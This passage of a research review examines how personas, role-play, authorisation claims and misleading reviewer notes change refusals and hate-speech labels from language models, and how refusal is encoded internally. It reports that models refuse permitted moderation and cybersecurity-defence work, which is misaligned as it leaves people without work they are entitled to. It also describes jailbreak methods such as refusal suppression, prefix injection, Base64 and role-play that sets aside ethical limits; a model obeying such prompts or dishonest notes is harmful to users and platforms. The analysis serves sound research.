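The evidence on professional roles is thin. In Ngueajio and colleagues' study, the role of a charity worker removed most of Command R7B's few refusals. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of 162 roles on factual tasks, in which the roles were no more accurate than control prompts. That result may not apply to moderation, because a moderator role also explains why someone is submitting abusive text. Still, there is more reason to hope that adding a moderator role will reduce refusals than that it will improve labels.

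### Personas that cause refusals

Demographic personas can make a model refuse a task it would otherwise do. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability on 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The newest models date from 2024, and the largest has 32 billion parameters.

The models did three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is. Each task had nine prompts, which combined three phrasings with three answer formats. One format let the model answer freely, another asked for only the label, and the strictest also told the model it had to pick one of the options.

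Testing all 15 personas with all nine wordings would take 135 prompts per text. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues instead drew ten random combinations for each text, a form of Monte Carlo sampling. Over thousands of texts, each persona and each wording still came up often enough to estimate its average effect, with less than a tenth of the prompts. But different personas rate partly different texts, so the design can't show how all 15 would rate a particular comment.

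With personas, the models refused on average 14.7% of the offensiveness prompts, 5.6% of the politeness prompts and 1.4% of the logical ones. The offensiveness average is high mostly because two old Llama 2 models refused 77% and 87% of the time. Without them, the average is about 5%, and the median model refused about 2%.

These are the results on offensiveness for six of the models. The figures without a persona come from subtracting the reported increase.

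| Model | No persona | Persona, all formats | Persona, free answer | Persona, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 75.0% | 87.4% | 74.3% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 23.5% | 54.6% | 7.4% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0% | 17.3% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 13.2% | 39.7% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 3.8% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen1.5 32B and the two Gemma models refused almost only when they were given a persona and allowed to answer at length. Asking for only the label removed these refusals, so a moderator whose program needs one word would have seen almost no persona effect. A researcher who asked for an explained rating would have lost up to half the data. Llama 2, by contrast, refused more when told to give only a label.

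Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues may have overcounted refusals in the free-answer format. They treated any response that opened with a stock phrase, such as an apology or a reminder that the speaker is an AI, as a refusal. The free format let a model open with such a reminder and then give a rating, which would still count as a refusal.

### Which models and which personas

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas matter less as models become more capable. The Llama and Qwen families fit this conclusion, since the newest models in both almost never refused. The Gemma family doesn't fit, because the first-generation models refused less than 0.2% of the offensiveness prompts and Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2%. Size doesn't explain the refusals either, since Qwen1.5 32B refused 17.3% and Qwen1.5 7B refused 0.4%. How a developer trained a particular release seems to matter more than how capable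 it is.

To compare the influences on refusal, they calculated how much the refusal rate shifts when one factor is known. For an outcome that is either a refusal or not, this comes down to

importance of a factor = average of |refusal rate for one of its values − overall refusal rate|,

up to a scaling constant. Which model answered mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and finally the wording.

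The low rank of wording is a little misleading. The measure treats each factor separately, and the answer format shifted Llama 2 in the opposite direction from most other models, so part of its effect cancels out. With a persona, Gemma 2 9B refused 40% of the time under one answer format and never under another.

Refusal rates also differed between personas. Averaged over models and tasks, they were highest for the Black (14.7%) and White (12.3%) personas and lowest for the man (4.3%) and the able-bodied person (4.2%). The transgender and Muslim personas were in between, at about 8%. In a regression that controlled for model, task and wording, the odds of a refusal were about 13 times as high for the Black persona as for the man.

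Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues see this as bias against vulnerable groups, but the high refusal rate for the White persona doesn't fit that explanation well. The models may have been reluctant to speak for any race. Declining to impersonate someone is different from declining to rate a comment, but both leave a moderator without a label.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suggested in their September 2025 preprint that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas. They left that remark out of the abstract of the version published in November and wrote instead that some personas further increase refusals in some models. Both statements fit the data, since the effect was close to zero in most of the models and large in a few.

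By contrast, *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that personas made safety-trained models less likely to refuse requests to write hateful text. The share of persona prompts that got a usable response still ranged from 12% for Claude 3 Haiku to 99% for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Political personas and who gets protected

A persona that doesn't cause refusals can still change the labels. Civelli and colleagues studied this with politically extreme personas. They took 200,000 short descriptions of invented people and had six open models answer a 62-question political test as each person. The test places a respondent on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, they picked 100 extreme personas from each of the four corners, plus 200 each from the far economic left and right.

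The models then labelled 10,000 text comments or 458 memes as hateful or not. Accuracy hardly moved for most of them:

| Model | Material | No persona | Average over personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Text | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Text | 80.8% | 81.3% |
| Idefics3 8B | Memes | 61.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Memes | 63.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Memes | 72.1% | 71.0% |

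The exception was Qwen2.5-VL 7B, whose detection rate for hateful memes fell below 10% with personas. Its accuracy stayed above 50% only because it labeled nearly every meme harmless.

For the other models, the stable accuracy hides a change in the kind of error. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 31.5% of the comments as hateful when it played authoritarian right-wing personas and 36.7% when it played libertarian left-wing ones. The published precision and recall imply that about 2,180 of the 10,000 comments were hateful, which makes it possible to work out the approximate number of errors:

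| Llama 3.1 70B playing | Hateful comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | All errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 570 | 1,540 | 2,110 | 78.9% |
| Libertarian left | 360 | 1,850 | 2,210 | 77.9% |

The left-wing personas caught about 210 more hateful comments but wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless ones. Accuracy fell by only one percentage point because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. A forum worried about abuse would disagree with one worried about censorship over which persona did better, and they couldn't use accuracy to decide.

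Errors can also move from one group of victims to another. Civelli and colleagues tested this with 688 Reddit posts that attack political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. These are some of the shares that the two larger text models recognised as hateful:

| Target of the attack | Llama 3.1 70B, left persona | Llama 3.1 70B, right persona | Qwen2.5 32B, left persona | Qwen2.5 32B, right persona |
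|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 70% | 51% | 54% | 37% |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% | 50% | 44% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% | 45% | 51% |
| Conservatives | 54% | 62% | 43% | 51% |

Both models more readily recognised hate against the persona's own political side. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B didn't show this pattern, and its left-wing personas instead flagged more attacks on every group, including conservatives.

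If a dataset contains two groups, A and B, then

overall accuracy = (share of A × accuracy on A) + (share of B × accuracy on B).

Changing the persona can raise the detection rate for attacks on one group and lower it for the other, leaving the total almost the same. Suppose a site receives 100 hateful posts about Democrats and 100 about Republicans. At Llama 3.1 70B's rates, a left-wing persona would catch 65 of the posts about Democrats and 56 of those about Republicans, for a total of 121. A right-wing persona would catch 49 and 68, for a total of 117. But the right-wing persona would leave up 51 of the attacks on Democrats, compared with 35 for the left-wing one.

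This experiment's results for political posts include no run without a persona, so it isn't clear whether left-wing personas became more sensitive to attacks on the left or right-wing ones became less so. Every post was hateful, so the test also couldn't measure how often a persona would flag harmless political posts. The personas were extreme by design, and an ordinary one would probably shift the labels less.

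When Llama 3.1 70B played the 400 personas, at least one disagreed with the others on 96% of the political posts. This figure includes posts on which only one persona dissented, so Cohen's kappa is a better measure. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the political posts, kappa averaged 0.58 between personas from the same political corner and 0.41 between personas from different ones. On the general hate-speech comments, the averages were 0.88 and 0.84, so the personas' politics mattered much more when the posts were about politics.

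### Personality types

Personality descriptions have produced much larger differences. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types with four-letter codes. The third letter, for example, shows whether a person decides by thinking (T) or feeling (F).

Yuan and colleagues first surveyed 293 students and university staff, who judged 20 offensive texts, half of them labeled hate speech in the original dataset. People with the ESFP personality type called 67.5% of the texts hate speech, while three other types stayed below 50%. They conclude that feeling types are more sensitive to offensive content. But the 16 types averaged only about 18 people each, and one of the three lowest-scoring types, ESFJ, was a feeling type.

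They then gave the official descriptions of the types to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered yes or no to whether each text was hate speech, for 365 texts from CREHate, 1,142 from HateXplain and 20,620 from Davidson. On Davidson, changing the persona could change a model's answer on most comments. Qwen2.5 7B gave different answers as ENFP and ESFP on 63% of them, although the two types differ by a single letter. INTJ and ISTJ also differ by one letter, but their answers differed on 8%.

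As an ESFP, Qwen gave "yes" a higher internal score than "no" for every comment, so it called all 20,620 hate speech. The 63% disagreement is therefore the share of comments it called harmless as an ENFP.

The 63% also comes from the most extreme of 120 possible pairs, on the dataset where the models' labels differed most from the human ones. All the Davidson comments used here were at least offensive, so the models had to separate hate speech from language that was only offensive. Almost all the models disagreed with the human labels more than 70% of the time under most personas. Civelli and colleagues used a wider mix of texts and averaged over 100 personas at a time, which reduces the effect of unusual personas. These choices probably explain much of why they found differences of a few points and Yuan and colleagues found 63%.

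Neither study supports using personas to stand in for real people. Feeling types among the survey respondents labeled more texts hateful, whereas in the models the thinking and judging traits raised confidence that a text was hateful. Yuan and colleagues also found that some traits affected the models more than they affected people. A researcher who used personas to simulate a panel of annotators could get plenty of disagreement that doesn't match how real groups disagree.

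### When users say they are authorised

In cybersecurity, telling a model who is asking may have made it less willing to help, the opposite of what a moderator might expect. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests, all legitimate, that students sent to chat models during a US competition in which they defended live computer systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

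The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. The wording made a large difference:

| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Without attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload" | 11.2% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without a sign of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With a sign of authorisation | 21.8% |
| The authorised requests, rewritten to remove that sign | 13.7% |
| With both attack vocabulary and a sign of authorisation | 50.0% |

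The comparison between 21.8% and 11.6% can't show that mentioning authorisation caused refusals, because students may have mentioned it mostly when their requests looked dangerous. The rewritten requests are better evidence, since they keep the task roughly the same. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models treated the claim as a sign that the request was sensitive, or as a familiar jailbreak trick.

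This effect is based on few requests, however. The published rates imply that only about 140 requests contained a sign of authorisation, so the rewriting reduced refusals from about 30 to about 19. The 50% figure seems to come from about ten requests. Campbell and colleagues also describe rewriting the refused prompts. If they didn't rerun the others, the refusal rate could only go down, and some of the drop may have come from models answering differently on a second try.

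The measurements were rough in other ways too. Words such as "competition" and "our network" were counted as signs of authorisation, although they hardly claim permission. The refusal detector searched for phrases that included warnings about misuse, so it could count a helpful answer with a warning as a refusal. In a sample of 200 responses, it classified 50% as refusals, while human annotators classified 35% that way.

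A label is also of little use to an impostor, unlike some of the things the students asked for, such as a password-guessing tool. The study therefore gives moderators reason to test claims of authority before relying on them, but not to expect them to backfire. Citing an authority raised compliance in Meincke and colleagues' experiments, so the effect of such claims doesn't always run in the same direction. A neutral description of the task ("decide whether this comment breaks the following rule") gives the model the relevant context without a claim of authority.

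### When a reviewer disagrees

Claimed roles have a clearer effect after a model has labeled a post. On many platforms, a model judges the post, a human reviewer comments, and the model then reconsiders. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the reviewer is wrong or dishonest.

They had each model label a post as hateful or normal. They then showed it the same post again with its earlier answer and a note saying that a trained human annotator had chosen the opposite label. They call this *whitewashing* when the note labeled a hateful post normal, and *smearing* when it labeled a harmless post hateful. The posts came from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and the Implicit Hate Corpus.

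The notes came in four forms. The simplest only stated the opposite label. The others added a rule that made the definition of hate speech narrower or wider, a reason specific to the post, or both. GPT-5.1 wrote the reasons, and people checked that they were relevant and sounded plausible.

This table shows how much accuracy each model lost on SBIC, as a percentage of its accuracy before the note. This percentage is close to the *flip rate*, the share of correct labels that the note reversed.

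| Model | Hateful posts, label only | Harmless posts, label only | Hateful posts, rule and reason | Harmless posts, rule and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4% | 4% | 28% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% | 41% | 28% | 51% |
| Claude 4.5 | 36% | 65% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 1% | 8% | 8% | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14% | 53% | 55% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 50% | 99% | 89% |

Claude, Qwen and Llama each reversed at least half of their correct labels on at least one kind of post after a note that gave no reason. GPT-5.1 mostly kept its correct labels until the note included an argument. Accuracy before the note did not predict which models would change their labels, since GPT-5.1, Gemini and Claude all started between 84% and 86%.

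Most of the models were easier to push towards "hateful" than towards "normal". Across the four kinds of note, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B reversed an average of 57% of their correct "normal" labels on SBIC and 20.5% of their correct "hateful" ones. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, the figures were 67% and 14%. Getting a harmless post taken down would therefore usually be easier than defending a hateful one. Llama 3.1 8B was easier to push towards "normal", and a note with a narrower definition alone reversed more than 99% of its "hateful" labels on both collections.

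Some reversals are arguably appropriate, because platforms define hate speech differently and a reviewer's note may supply a new definition for the model to apply. This holds for the notes that contained a rule, but not for those that only stated a label. The study also has no condition in which the model reconsidered its first answer without a note, so some reversals may come from being asked twice. After a misleading note, a neutral request to reconsider lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by another 9 to 14%.

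Some deference to reviewers is useful, because reviewers are often right. When Lu and colleagues used a note supporting the correct label, accuracy for Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B rose by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with a fall of 26 points when the note was wrong. On these figures, a reviewer who commented on every post would have to be right about 64% of the time for the notes to do more good than harm. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are random, which a dishonest reviewer's would not be.

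### Defences against misleading reviewers

Lu and colleagues tried three defences that change only the prompt, and one that retrains the model. These are the results for Qwen3 8B on SBIC, with notes that contained both a rule and a reason:

| Condition | Overall accuracy | On hateful posts | On harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the note | 76% | 85% | 67% |
| After the note, no defence | 22% | 38% | 6% |
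| A second reviewer argues for the correct label | 54% | 99.8% | 8% |
| The model rechecks and ignores instructions in the note | 28% | 35% | 21% |
| The model sets the reviewer's opinion aside | 44% | 42% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned model, after the note | 85% | 89% | 81% |

Adding a second reviewer appears to be the best prompt defence, but it mostly made Qwen classify everything as hateful. Since half the posts were hateful, a program that always answered "hateful" would score 50%. The defence also requires someone to know the correct label already, which makes the model's classification unnecessary.

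Telling Qwen to set aside the reviewer's opinion recovered less than half of its lost accuracy, and Gemma 4 E4B gained less than three points from either instruction. A platform can get a better result by hiding the reviewer's note from the model, or by keeping the first label and sending disagreements to another person.

Fine-tuning on examples of rebuttals worked much better. Llama 3.1 8B scored 86% on SBIC after a misleading note, up from 4% before the training. The training also raised accuracy without any note from 73% to 87%, so part of the improvement came from learning to label the posts better. But the fine-tuning results cover only misleading notes, so a model that had learned to ignore all reviewers would do just as well. Such a model would also ignore a reviewer who had spotted a real mistake.

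## Why do these prompts change what a model does?

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. *Competing objectives* means a model's training to refuse harmful requests conflicts with its training to follow instructions and produce likely text. *Mismatched generalisation* means a model can handle some kinds of prompt its safety training never covered. Other researchers have since looked inside open models to find which step changes when a prompt prevents a refusal.

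### Competing objectives

On this account, refusal suppression works in two steps. First, the rules against apologies and certain words make the model less likely to start with the words that usually open a refusal, so it starts with something else. Then, once it has begun an answer, its training on ordinary text makes it likely to continue, because people seldom write half an answer and then decline.

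Prefix injection relies on the same tendency. The model follows the instruction about how to begin its answer because the instruction looks harmless. When Wei and colleagues changed the opening to "Hello!", which a refusal could easily follow, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers that the original prefix had produced.

When a moderator asks whether the insult under the holiday photo is toxic or non-toxic, the model may tend to apologise instead of answering. Banning apologies makes that opening less likely and leaves the label as the obvious answer. The model's tendency to continue an answer it has started matters less here than in a long answer, because the label is only one word. The ban therefore works mostly by changing the first word or two. Those words are also the label, so rules that make some words less likely can change the label as well as prevent the refusal.

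### Mismatched generalisation

Language models learn from far more varied text than their safety training contains. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and numbers. GPT-4 had learned to read it, but OpenAI had probably never trained the model to refuse requests written in it. They also mention unusual output formats such as JSON, and long lists of unrelated requests.

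If GPT-4o mini's safety training was mostly in English, its tendency to refuse may carry over only weakly to Chinese. This could explain why it refused so few of the Chinese comments in Im and colleagues' study. A similar gap in training could also cause false refusals, if safety training contained few requests to label hateful text.

Both explanations are hypotheses about training. Wei and colleagues supported them by using them to design jailbreaks that worked, but experiments with prompts can't show what happens inside the model. The explanations are also loose enough to fit many results after the fact. For example, a prompt that asks the model to play an unrestricted character might work because the model follows the instruction, or because its safety training included too little fiction.

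### Measuring refusal inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called *activations*. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Each token's list depends on the tokens before it as well, so the list for the last token can reflect the whole prompt.

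Researchers can average these lists over many prompts and compare the averages. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They define

refusal direction = mean activations on harmful requests − mean activations on harmless requests.

Adding this difference to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. This is causal evidence, because only the activations changed and the prompts stayed the same. All 13 open models tested, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, had such a direction.

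The refusal direction also provides a way to measure how similar a prompt's activations are to those of requests the model refuses. The measure is the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and the direction, which ranges from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (the opposite direction).

It is less clear what the direction represents. The model usually refused the harmful requests but not the harmless ones, so the difference between them could reflect harm, refusal or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might stand for something like "danger". The distinction matters to moderators because a prompt that makes a model worse at detecting harm would make its labels less accurate, whereas one that only makes it less inclined to refuse might not affect them.

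### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harmfulness from refusal in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last of the markers that chat software adds after the request to show that the model's reply comes next. Removing these markers lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%.

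The useful cases are those in which harm and refusal come apart. Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused, then calculated for each

score = similarity to refused harmful requests − similarity to accepted harmless requests.

| Request | At the end of the request | Just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to harmful requests | Closer to accepted requests |
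| Harmless but refused | Closer to harmless requests | Closer to refused requests |

So the activations mostly reflected harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal just before the reply. This finding rests on average similarities, which by themselves show only a correlation.

To test causation, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that judges a request harmful should answer "Certainly" here, where it would usually refuse. They then shifted the activations along either the refusal direction or a harmfulness direction, which they calculated in the same way at the end of the request.

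Shifting a harmless request towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting it towards refusal mostly left the answer at "No". For harmful requests, shifting away from harmfulness produced "No", but shifting away from refusal did not.

The harmfulness result is convincing because the shift produced the opposite of a refusal word. The refusal result is more ambiguous because "No" is a typical refusal word, so the refusal direction could make it more likely regardless of how the model represented harm. Shifting harmless requests away from refusal also tended to produce "Certainly", which suggests that the direction partly controls whether the model answers with a negative or affirmative word.

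The question Zhao and colleagues added is close to a moderation task, so this preference for "yes" could affect labels. If a prompt that suppresses refusals has a similar effect, it might push a yes-or-no label towards "yes". This is a guess, because they shifted activations and didn't test such a prompt. A moderator can check by running the model twice, asking first whether each comment breaks the rule and then whether it is acceptable. A model that prefers "yes" will answer "yes" to both questions for some comments.

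In moderation, a model may therefore recognise harm correctly and still refuse to label it, so a missing label doesn't show that the model couldn't classify the comment. However, Zhao and colleagues' texts were requests addressed to the model. A moderation prompt is more complicated because it puts a harmful text inside a harmless request.

### Refusals of harmless tasks

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied false refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model ordinary language tasks on alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of a question about killing someone, and compared its refusals of these tasks with its refusals of harmful requests.

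The false refusals had a direction of their own, which only partly matched the general refusal direction (a cosine similarity of 0.41 at one of the middle layers). The activations were grouped mainly by task, and a refused sentiment request looked much more like other sentiment requests than like a refused harmful one. When Maskey and colleagues weakened the general refusal direction, the model became less likely to refuse, but mostly on the wrong requests:

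| Change to the activations | False refusals | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 65% |
| General refusal direction weakened | 25% | 20% |
| Adjustment specific to each task | 0% | 30% |

If false refusals in labelling also depend on the task, a jailbreak's success on harmful requests may be a poor predictor of how many missing labels it would recover. It could remove refusals that the vendor wants and still leave some of the false refusals that prevent a moderator from getting labels.

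The evidence for this is thin. The main dataset contained only 48 false refusals, 20 from sentiment analysis and 28 from translation, so it mostly compares two tasks. Maskey and colleagues ran each test once. They also counted every refusal to translate as false, even when the text was a question about making chlorine gas at home. Someone who holds the content-based view would dispute that. However, in a larger set of 12 tasks and 3,725 prompts, the model refused the same text under some tasks but not others.

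### What role-play changes

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, asked whether role-play interferes with a model's ability to recognise harm or to refuse after recognising it. They took 920 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks and wrote a harmless counterpart to each, on the same topic and in the same form. They put both versions into four role-play prompts, which gave the model the professional role of academic threat analyst, military intelligence officer, security tester or historian. The prompts also included a fictional scenario and instructions on how to answer, some of which set aside ethical limits.

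The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. Without role-play, they refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With role-play, the average refusal rate over the four prompts was never above 10.4%. For every model except Gemma, adding the role-play also meant dropping a short system message, which may explain a little of the drop in refusals.

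To see what had changed inside, Chowdhury and colleagues measured how different the activations were for the harmful and harmless versions of a request. Let **r** be the average difference for the plain requests and **d** the average difference with role-play. The share of the original difference that remains is

(**d** · **r**) / (**r** · **r**),

where the dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A value of 1 means that role-play leaves the difference at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means that none of it remains there. These are the results for the later layers of three of the models:

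| Outcome with role-play | At the request | Where the reply begins |
|---|---|---|
| The model stopped refusing | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| The model still refused | Not quoted here | 0.26 to 0.30 |

When role-play stopped the models from refusing, most of the difference in how they processed harmful and harmless requests was still present at the request, but little of it remained at the start of the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that role-play mainly disrupts the step between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it.

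Part of that contrast comes from how it was measured. In these models, a token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so instructions placed after the request can't change the activations at the request. The comparison with requests the models still refused is also uneven. With the academic prompt, Llama stopped refusing 453 requests from one benchmark and kept refusing only four.

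The measurements are correlational, so Chowdhury and colleagues also edited the activations where the reply begins. Restoring the lost difference brought back refusals, up to 100% of the time in the best settings. However, they tested this on the same requests they had used to calculate the edit. In later tests on separate requests, edits that reversed the effect of the scenario reduced harmful answers in all four models. This is causal evidence that activations at that point influence refusal. But the scenario edits also increased refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so they made the models refuse more in general rather than specifically restoring the link between harm and refusal.

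The persona itself did relatively little. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each prompt into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer, then tested every combination. These are the average increases in harmful answers:

| Part added | Already in the prompt | Increase in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Closing instructions | Scenario | 53.7 points |
| Scenario | Closing instructions | 38.4 points |
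| Persona | Scenario and closing instructions | 12.4 points |

A moderator who credits a character for fewer refusals may therefore be seeing the effect of the instructions that came with it.

Role-play also damaged answers to the harmless requests. When the prompt used the security-testing scenario and its closing instructions, an automated judge rated only 14.3% of Llama's answers to these requests as useful. It rated 57.4% as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and found unrequested harmful help in 31.4%. The judge saw only the first 256 tokens of each answer, and Chowdhury and colleagues had no representative human check of its ratings. Still, a prompt that disrupts answers to harmless requests this much could plausibly distort labels too.

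### Why a fixed answer format can prevent refusals

A prompt that asks for a fixed answer format can reduce refusals even if it doesn't mention refusing. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B questions from a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, both with and without the answer options. Both models refused some of the open-ended versions, Llama more often than Qwen, but almost never refused to pick a letter. They picked the correct letter about as often on questions whose open-ended versions they tended to refuse as on the others.

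In Llama, activations for open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. With answer options, the same questions had a similarity of about 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. The model chose a letter in its middle layers, whereas the refusal signal built up gradually for open questions. The instruction to answer with a letter mattered more than the options themselves, and it worked equally well in the system prompt and the user's message.

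Attention heads are components that carry information between tokens. To test the cause, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled ten of the heads that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads had little effect. Choosing a letter therefore seems to suppress refusal, but these heads explain only a small part of the difference. The effect was weaker in Qwen.

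A label is also a choice from a fixed list, which may be why the Qwen1.5 and Gemma models tested by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues stopped refusing when asked for only a rating. Llama 2, however, refused more often under the same instruction. For a moderator, a fixed format is worth trying before a ban on refusals because the format doesn't forbid words the model might need.

### Do different jailbreaks work in the same way?

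Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found signs that different types of jailbreak share a mechanism. They calculated the average change each type made to the activations of four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The types included refusal suppression, AIM and Evil Confidant. The changes were mostly similar, with cosine similarities of about 0.4 to 0.6.

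They then took jailbreaks that had worked and subtracted the change associated with another type. Subtracting the refusal-suppression change left at most 5% of them working on average, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random change of the same size. This is causal evidence that the jailbreaks have something in common. But the test used only successful jailbreaks, so a change that made the model refuse everything would have stopped them just as well.

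Ball and colleagues also found that most successful jailbreaks reduced a measure of perceived harm. If these prompts do impair a model's recognition of harm, they might make it miss hateful comments. But the size of the reduction didn't track success. Evil Confidant worked on 97% of requests to Qwen1.5 14B while lowering the measure relatively little. Ball and colleagues measured perceived harm at the marker that ends the user's message, where Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that activations mostly reflect refusal. When they averaged over the whole request, the reduction was smaller in three of the four models. The evidence that jailbreaks impair recognition of harm is therefore weak as well as correlational.

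Zhao and colleagues' comparison suggests that the effect depends on the type of jailbreak. Prompt templates and strings of meaningless characters reduced the refusal signal but often left the harmfulness signal high. Persuasive rewrites sometimes made a harmful request register as harmless. Persuasion may therefore be a greater risk to moderation labels, although these rewrites changed the request itself, while a moderator's prompt normally leaves the comment unchanged.

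Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, argue more strongly for separate mechanisms. They applied 35 types of attack to 300 harmful requests and trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict which attempts would succeed. On five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on familiar types of attack, and over 80% of the time for three of the models, compared with 50% for guessing.

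The probes did much worse on types of attack they hadn't seen in training. Their average accuracy was typically below 70% and often fell below chance. Mistral's model was the exception. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt.

Poor transfer could have a simpler cause. If a probe learned to recognise each type of attack and how often it succeeds, it would predict well on familiar attacks and poorly on new ones, even if all of them worked in the same way. Kirch and colleagues changed how often the models complied by using the probes to edit activations, so the probes had picked up something that affects compliance, but this doesn't show that each attack works through its own mechanism.

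The two sets of findings are compatible if different prompts affect a common refusal signal through different features. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) supports a similar view. It reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but shifting activations along any of them produced much the same trade-off between wanted and false refusals. A vendor or moderator still can't assume that a result for one jailbreak applies to another.

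### Larger and commercial models

Studying activations requires access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have. Arditi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Chowdhury and colleagues repeated some measurements on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Most of the other evidence comes from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The detailed evidence for the separate encoding of harm and refusal, the distinct directions for false refusals and the effect of forcing a letter comes only from small open models. Wei and colleagues tested commercial models, but only by changing prompts.

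Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Chowdhury and colleagues mostly switched this off in Qwen3, the only one of their four main models that offered it. A model that reasons first has more chances to detect that a request is harmful, or that a moderator is only asking for a label, so whether it refuses may be determined later than the point these experiments examined.

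A moderator using a commercial model can still investigate a refusal by asking the model to choose a label for the comment from a fixed list. If it picks the right label, it can recognise the abuse, and the wording of the original task probably caused the refusal. If it picks the wrong label, preventing refusals won't fix the underlying problem.

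## How are defences against these prompts tested?

Researchers test a defence against jailbreaks by sending a model harmful requests, some of them combined with refusal suppression or an unrestricted character, and counting the harmful answers. A careful test also includes harmless requests, to find out how many of them the defended model refuses. Besides the attack success rate, this gives a second figure:

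false-refusal rate = harmless requests that the model refuses / all harmless requests

The attack success rate and the false-refusal rate mean little on their own, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and a false-refusal rate of 100%. Moderators mostly care about false refusals, since a defence that stops every jailbreak but also causes the model to refuse to label insults makes their problem worse.

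Both rates depend on who or what labels responses as refusals or harmful answers. In a test with thousands of responses, a program or another model usually does the labelling, and its mistakes can change the rates by more than the defence does.

### Detecting refusals

*Keyword matching* is the way to count refusals that takes the least computation. A program searches each response for stock phrases, such as apologies or "as an AI". The list in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) also includes "illegal" and "unethical", so a model that correctly labelled a post "illegal" would be counted as refusing.

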